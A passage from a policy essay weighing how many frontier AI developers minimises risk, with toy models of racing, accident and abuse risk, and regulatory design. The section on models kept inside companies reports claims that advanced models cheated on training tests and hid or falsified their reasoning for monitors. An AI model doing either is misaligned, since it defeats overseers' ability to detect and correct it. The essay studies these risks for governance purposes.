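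An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Some developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a similar model, and publication would in fact do harm worth −1 on some scale. Each developer estimates the value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer wrongly concludes that publication is good if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of n developers publishes is:

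1 − (1 − 0.16)<sup>n</sup>

Suppose the harm is real and each developer independently has an 84 percent chance of judging it correctly. The chance that at least one gets it wrong is 58 percent with five developers and 97 percent with twenty, even if none of them acts selfishly.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage members of a group from acting alone. The members could discuss the step until they agreed, treat the others' restraint as evidence against acting, or defer to a shared rule such as a vote. In the example, five developers who published only when at least three of them favoured it would make the mistake about 3 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single developer with nobody to consult.

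The curse therefore supports shared decisions on dangerous and irreversible steps, but not necessarily fewer developers. Shared decisions also have weaknesses. If the developers all rely on the same mistaken test, voting won't correct the error. If any developer can veto a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group will block some models it should release. And as the subscribers' lawsuit showed, competitors who decide together what to release may face antitrust claims.

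Racing adds to the danger, because a developer that expects to lose has a reason to skip precautions. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

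When the teams know each other's capabilities, a few lines of algebra give the result. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the next team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to that team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The team stays back only if:

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

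A leader whose safety level exceeds Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, gets overtaken. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the highest safety level that keeps the leader ahead is 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(n + 1) for n teams, or a third with two teams and a sixth with five. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster therefore rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five.

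These percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model assumes that the winner takes everything and that nobody enforces a minimum level of safety. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams are most dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill. A regulator who could impose the same high level of safety on every team would remove the reason to skimp on it without removing any teams. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. Public reports of what each AI model can do might therefore make a race more dangerous, even though they help outsiders judge that model's risks.

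### An invented model of the best number of developers

A toy model can put the two dangers together. Every number in it is invented. Each developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophic accident in a year, and the accidents are independent. With n developers, the yearly chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The yearly chance that somebody abuses the power that AI brings is 0.2/n, so it is 20 percent with one developer and 4 percent with five. Adding the two gives the total risk:

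risk = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> + 0.2/n

(This counts a year with both an accident and an abuse twice, but in most of the cases below that makes little difference.)

| Developers | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 21% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 26.6% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| 14 | 52.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 65.2% | 19.2% | 3.0% |

At a 1 percent accident rate, one developer and twenty are about equally dangerous, for opposite reasons. Five are much safer than either. When p is small, another developer adds about p to the accident risk and takes about 0.2/n<sup>2</sup> off the risk of abuse. These balance when:

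n ≈ √(0.2/p)

The best number of companies is therefore 2 when p is 5 percent, about 4 when p is 1 percent, and about 14 when p is 0.1 percent. Two people who agree about the danger of concentrated power could still disagree about whether three companies are too few, if one thinks AI is more accident-prone than the other does.

Better checks on power, by contrast, favor a single developer. If they cut the risk of abuse to 0.02/n for n developers, one developer at a 1 percent accident rate has a total risk of 3 percent and five have 5.3 percent. A well-supervised single project would then be slightly safer than a well-supervised market, and both would be safer than five companies with no such checks. Hadshar and Davidson similarly think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly makes more difference than whether there is one project or several. But they doubt that anyone could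 keep a single project well supervised.

Among other simplifications, the model treats accidents as independent. They may not be, because developers use similar methods. If one hidden flaw would make all the models fail together, twenty developers have the same 1 percent accident risk as one, and their total risk is only 2 percent. Amodei wrote in September that incidents like the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. That suggests developers share at least some weaknesses.

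A race between developers would make the risk from each one rise with the number of developers, which is an argument for having fewer of them. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to estimate that risk, or even to know who has a frontier model.

Developers also differ in capability, and ignoring this may be the most serious omission. Economists often account for unequal market shares by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives an equivalent number of equal firms. If one developer has 80 percent of the AI capability and four others have 5 percent each, the result is about 1.5. The risk of abuse is then 13 percent, compared with 4 percent for five equal developers. But all five can still cause an accident, so if each has a 1 percent accident rate, the total risk is about 18 percent, twice that of five equal developers. A market with one dominant company and several careless followers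 could therefore have most of the abuse risk of a concentrated market and most of the accident risk of a market with many developers.

In his November essay, Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI models and how well society governs them. In the risk model's terms, he would try to reduce p instead of arguing about n. Lowering p from 1 to 0.1 percent cuts the risk with five developers from 8.9 to 4.5 percent, but it barely helps with one developer, where nearly all of the danger is abuse.

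### Models that stay inside the companies

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

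Mills describes two technical reasons for their concern. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

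Keeping such a model internal makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, because they can't reach it to get around its safeguards, and it leaves the company with far fewer users to watch. But someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still escape control while staff are testing it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

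Non-release also creates a stronger form of the division Howard described, because the public doesn't get even a restricted version of the best model. Some insiders suggested that companies could share the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics without releasing the model. Patients could then get new medicines, but the companies would still decide which problems to use the model on.

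The gap can grow if a company uses its internal model for research. For example, a company might start six months ahead of its rivals and use its model to double the speed of its research. If the rivals continue at the old pace, after a year the company will have made 24 months' progress to their 12, and its lead will have grown to 18 months. Outsiders might not notice, because estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months are based on comparisons with released models and don't include models that companies keep to themselves.

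Exclusive access to a frontier model could let a company or government exploit flaws in encryption that nobody else knows about. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needed too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Anthropic disclosed the discovery. If a company or government had found a practical attack and kept it secret, it could have read other people's encrypted data, and nobody outside would have known to change the standards.

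For now, the profit motive probably works against this kind of concentration. A company that withholds its best model loses sales, and several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, which here would mean releasing too much. The pressure to release models would weaken if a company could earn more by using its model itself, for example to design drugs or trade shares, than by renting it to customers. Internal-only use is much less dangerous with close rivals than with one clear leader, because companies with strong internal models would still limit each other's power.

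### Checks on companies and checks on governments

A company and a state would abuse concentrated capability in different ways. Companies have no army or police, and a government can fine them, break them up or arrest their executives. A company's leaders would need to gain power quietly, by building secret loyalty to themselves into the systems they sold, hiding a lead in capability or using political influence. A government already has soldiers and the legal right to use force, so it could abuse AI openly, by using it to replace people who might refuse orders.

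*Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in August that Altman feared too few people would control AI. In September, he warned against both losing control of powerful systems and concentrating them among a few entities, and he supported independent auditors (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Because his company, OpenAI, would be one of those entities, his support for outside checks is more significant than his warning.

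Auditors who look only for dangerous abilities could miss an abuse of power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want them to search for secret loyalties too, by examining the training data and process as well as the finished model. They also want developers to write rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, train their models to follow those rules, and prevent executives from secretly disabling the rules. They recommend giving several outside groups access to the strongest systems, so that the company's leaders are not the only people with expert AI advice.

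Forethought suggests limiting how far the leading developer can get ahead. A government could require the developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one. It could also require the developer to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best. If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals would never be more than about a year behind. This rule would reduce concentration, but it would also put powerful weights in more places where thieves might get them, somewhat raising the risk of accidents and misuse.

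Checks on a government have to work even when the person breaking the rules is in charge of enforcing them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that governments set rules in advance for what official AI systems may do, and buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems would then affect only part of the armed forces. Legislators and courts would also need capable AI of their own, or they would struggle to supervise a much better-equipped executive.

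Buying from several suppliers protects a government from a disloyal company, but it also makes any one company's refusal less effective. A refusal, like Anthropic's to the Pentagon over autonomous warfare, is a check on the state, and a government with several suppliers can get around it by switching to a more willing one. A law that made every supplier's military AI reject clearly unlawful orders would avoid this problem, as long as the government couldn't secretly waive it.

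| | Abuse by a company's leaders | Abuse by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Likely method | Secret loyalties, a hidden lead, political influence | Replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI |
| Who could stop it now | Regulators, courts, rivals, staff | Legislators, courts, voters, soldiers and officials who refuse |
| Proposed checks | Audits for loyalties, outside access, limits on the lead | Rules for official AI, several suppliers, AI that rejects unlawful orders |
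| Main weakness | Auditors may depend on the company | The government may control the enforcers |

A joint project between companies and a government would weaken the checks on both, because the regulator would have a stake in the project it was supposed to supervise. Avoiding such a project doesn't require leaving the companies alone. Karpf wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power, and also calls the existing race between "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" a recipe for the worst outcomes.

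National rules can't determine how many developers exist worldwide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. A domestic slowdown would then have to end early or let China take the lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

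An international project might reduce both the race to build AGI and the danger of one country dominating the rest. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives reasons for and against such a project and a preferred design. In a Forethought interview, Hadshar compares control by the United Nations, a single government, private companies and a coalition of countries, and discusses whether the first developer of AGI could become a world government in practice. One model for a coalition is Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites commercially. Members' votes depended on their investment, so the United States could lead without owning everything. But a country that hosted an AI coalition's data centres could seize them, and its partners' votes would give them little power unless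 they had chips and copies of the model weights in their own countries.

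## Rules designed not to protect incumbents

Most rules that lawmakers have considered are far more modest than an international project, and how much they would help OpenAI, Anthropic and Google depends largely on their details. A rule can favour incumbents through fixed costs, slow approvals or officials' reliance on company advice. No design prevents all three problems, and some designs fix one but worsen another.

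### Why safety rules are easy to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf gives the fullest warning in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), which argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition is wider than Carpenter and Moss's because the organisation may have political power and needn't belong to the regulated industry, but narrower because the gain has to be unjust.

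Dickinson cites Metcalf's view that capture is likely when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. Because it changes so quickly, officials will need the companies' advice again each time they revise a test or threshold. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that in one year Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million combined. It adds that company briefings fill gaps in Congress's technical knowledge.

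Metcalf expects captured safety rules to entrench the leading companies and create unjust barriers for smaller developers, which would also harm the public. Surveys put support for regulating AI at 62 to 79 percent, but voters who want regulation are unlikely to read the clauses that exclude competitors. Captured rules could also reduce safety, because a test that the leading companies design around their own models may miss the faults those models share.

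Metcalf describes conditions that favor capture but does not count captured rules. The same conditions also help companies weaken rules that the public needs, which is mostly what companies had tried to do by 2026. Metcalf's argument therefore supports drafting rules carefully more than it supports having none.

### Private regulators that compete

Metcalf also reviews several proposed remedies and finds them inadequate or too little developed. One is the regulatory market, which Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* first proposed in December 2019. The government would decide what outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it, and every developer would have to hire one. Competition would reward the regulators that found cheaper or better ways to check a model. If one regulator refused a new developer, the developer could try another, so no single regulator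 could keep it out of the market.

Developers would choose which private regulator to pay, as they would with the evaluators in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, so regulators might compete by being lenient. The government is supposed to prevent this by withdrawing the licence of any regulator that misses its target. That works for common accidents, which officials can count, but a lenient AI regulator might look successful for years before its first catastrophe. Metcalf's doubts are therefore justified for the rare, very large harms that frontier rules mainly address.

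Clark later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield has kept developing the idea. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) combines regulatory markets with a register of frontier models. Registering would cost a newcomer little, and the government would at least know who has such a model.

### Rules for large developers

Lawmakers can spare small developers more directly by regulating companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. California and New York already use a revenue test, but combine it with a compute threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather drop.

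Their main evidence is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 veto. It beat many frontier models at coding, partly because it used more compute on each answer, but its training almost certainly took too little compute for the bill to cover it. Training compute is also hard to define. A law would have to say whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and companies could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold. A rule triggered by dangerous abilities would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them.

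This design removes fixed costs for small firms and addresses Sacks's complaint about firms with many models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report regularly on any dangerous abilities it finds, and again whenever it makes a decision likely to greatly increase capability. Nobody then has to decide what counts as a new model, and a company with 400 tailored models would file one regular report instead of 400 assessments.

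A company might try to evade the rule by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer if small developers can one day build models that help make biological weapons. They suggest only heavy spending on defences and perhaps restrictions on who may possess such models, though they think those restrictions would threaten personal liberty.

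The proposal also leaves open what the covered companies must do. The options Ball and Ramakrishnan describe range from public disclosure to the operating licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A law could exempt every start-up and still require a licence from any challenger that grew past $1 billion.

Howard and others who would regulate the uses of AI object to any rules covering developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond by pointing to HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans from companies that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. They think a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. Such a rule would cover far more businesses than one limited to the five to ten American companies at the frontier.

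*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) gives another reason to put duties on the original developer. In its mathematical model, one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it. A badly designed minimum standard for the adapter can reduce overall safety, because the first company spends less on safety and relies on the second to make up for it. Nobody has yet tested this on real companies, but the result suggests that shifting duties to small firms could harm safety as well as competition.

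### A new expert agency

None of this helps officials understand the technology. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect data and encourage competition. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that build up when a government keeps stretching old laws to fit new technology, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls on Anthropic's models.

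They don't think companies can supervise themselves through a body like FINRA, which has a federal agency behind it. The advocacy group Better Markets found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with that support. Some states are trying something in between. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

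An agency with its own testers would depend less on what companies told it, and no company could dismiss it. A hundred testers at the $400,000 salary that Karpf cited would cost $40 million a year. That total is small for the federal government, but the salary is far above its usual pay. If the agency paid much less, its best people would keep leaving for the companies they regulated, and a long ban on such moves would discourage many of them from joining.

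A duty to encourage competition would give a rejected newcomer grounds for appeal. It might also lead the agency to approve a risky model in order to add another supplier. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Politicians could also capture the agency. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, favours a commission of about five members, ideally independent of the president. But the Supreme Court has recently rejected most such independence, so Sunstein suggests a president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause. Nobody could enforce that promise. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes what a powerful regulator might do without such protection, including punishing companies that fell out of political favour and demanding secret access to their systems.

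*A Federal AI Authority*, a plan by Jason Poulos from a campaign for Congress in Massachusetts, would rely on staggered terms, dedicated funding and parallel state regulators if the courts ruled that federal regulators can't be protected from dismissal by the president. The state regulators are probably the most dependable of these safeguards because a president can't dismiss them, but a federal law that overrode state AI rules would remove this protection.

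Others would avoid a central agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise private certifiers. Developers who chose to join would get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. Ball notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to entry. This is a fair reading of their lobbying, but it is also a reason to be careful about offering them legal protection.

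### Public testing and public computing

A government could also pay for the tests. If a full set cost $5 million, testing twenty small developers' models would cost $100 million a year. A levy on large developers could cover this. At 0.1 percent of revenue, a company with $50 billion in sales would pay $50 million and one with $600 million would pay $600,000. The levy turns a fixed cost into a proportional one, so the smallest covered firm would no longer pay the largest share of its revenue. Incumbents could reasonably complain that they were paying for their rivals' tests.

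Publicly funded tests aren't necessarily independent of the industry. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* criticises the American and British safety institutes for developing many standards with firms such as Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in June 2025, a few months after Scale AI announced its partnership with the American institute. Wei and colleagues recommend building independently funded technical expertise outside the industry that officials can consult.

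Public computing addresses a barrier that existed before any regulation, the cost of computing power. California's SB 53 includes plans for a public cluster called CalCompute, if the state budget funds it. Renting 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each would cost a government about $175 million a year. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days, but one of 10<sup>26</sup> would take more than nine months. Such a cluster would help universities and efficient followers but would not bring many new companies to the frontier. If the government rented the chips from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, much of the money would go to incumbents or their investors. People who fear that each additional developer raises the risk of an accident would object to the subsidy itself.

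### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider whether a rule is worth keeping. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set a date for the Civil Aeronautics Board to close, and the Board had closed by the start of 1985. In AI, expiry dates would work best for lists of approved users. A list might lapse after 60 days unless an official published reasons for renewing it, so an emergency measure couldn't become permanent by default.

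Expiry dates can also cause good rules to lapse. The 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats expired at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to restore it. Companies that want weaker AI rules would only have to block a renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law. Expiry dates would therefore make sense for licences and lists, which can exclude competitors, but not for duties to report dangerous incidents.

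### Showing who asked for a rule

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry caused a change in policy, which outsiders can rarely get. Disclosure would help. At the Federal Communications Commission, people who meet officials about a pending rule generally have to file a public summary of what they said. A similar rule for Congress would have revealed Anthropic's draft bill before it leaked. Birhane and colleagues call for binding rules on contact between governments and the industry. Officials may object that people speak less freely on the record. Disclosure also can't show whether a regulator has come to think like the companies.

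Comments on proposed federal rules are already public, so researchers can study what evidence each side supplies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They removed copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664. They used language models to find every source each comment cited, and checked the method against 101 documents they had marked by hand.

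Civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length, and universities cited about 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should be full of citations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

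In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of all citations to a commenter's own organisation's work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities. An agency could ask all commenters to mark which evidence they had produced or paid for.

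The study is good evidence about what companies write in public comments but weak evidence about their influence. Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to comments, which may be where companies put their technical evidence. They also grouped all businesses together, so Google and a start-up that opposes it count the same. Many of the proposals had not led to a regulation, so the study couldn't test whether the evidence cited in comments changed anything. Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" for citing many kinds of source, but a group can do that and still choose only sources that agree with it.

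An agency may refer to a comment without following it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which leave researchers much less to count.

### A 60-day wait under two of these designs

Much depends on the design of a rule such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may help build its successor. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) describes how such a wait might work. The developer would send an auditor a fingerprint of each saved version of a model. Until the wait ended, the developer could use that version only for safety tests, though it could continue training. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early.

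During the wait, researchers have to use an older model, so how much the wait slows them depends on how good that model is. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated the wait in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. They found that it would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with a model only slightly behind the newest. A newcomer may not have a good older model, and the leading companies' terms generally forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, so the newcomer might have to use an open-weight model.

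Take three invented companies that spend $300 million, $1.2 billion and $20 billion a year on research, and suppose that each finishes one new model a year. With its older model, the incumbent works at 90 percent of the speed the new one would allow, while the start-up and the challenger work at 50 percent. Tests cost each company $5 million. The incumbent has booked its evaluators in advance, but the others have to wait 30 days for one. The cost as a share of a year's research budget is:

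(W + Q) × (1 − v) / 365 + T/R

W is the legal wait in days, Q is the queue for an evaluator, v is the speed of research with the older model, T is the cost of the tests and R is the research budget. The table gives the result for a 60-day wait, then a 90-day wait. Under public testing, the government pays for the tests and must start them at once. The developer trigger exempts companies that spend less than $1 billion on research.

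| Design | Start-up | Challenger | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for everyone, private tests | 14.0%, 18.1% | 12.7%, 16.9% | 1.7%, 2.5% |
| Developer trigger only | 0%, 0% | 12.7%, 16.9% | 1.7%, 2.5% |
| Public testing only | 8.2%, 12.3% | 8.2%, 12.3% | 1.6%, 2.5% |
| Both | 0%, 0% | 8.2%, 12.3% | 1.6%, 2.5% |

The developer trigger removes the start-up's burden but does not reduce the challenger's. With a 60-day wait, public testing cuts the challenger's burden by about a third, almost entirely by removing the queue. The $5 million for the tests hardly matters to a company of that size. Even with both designs, the challenger loses about five times as large a share of its research budget as the incumbent, because the challenger's older model is so much worse.

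Lawmakers could remove that remaining burden by requiring a wait only for models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. If that last model could be a rival's, a challenger that was only catching up wouldn't have to wait. But the challenger's model might have dangerous faults that the leader's equally capable model lacked, and without a wait, the challenger would already be using it to build the next one.

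A lighter rule would avoid the delay. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. A newcomer would have to write a report but could start using its new model immediately. Incumbents could do the same, so the rule would not by itself slow AI that improves AI.
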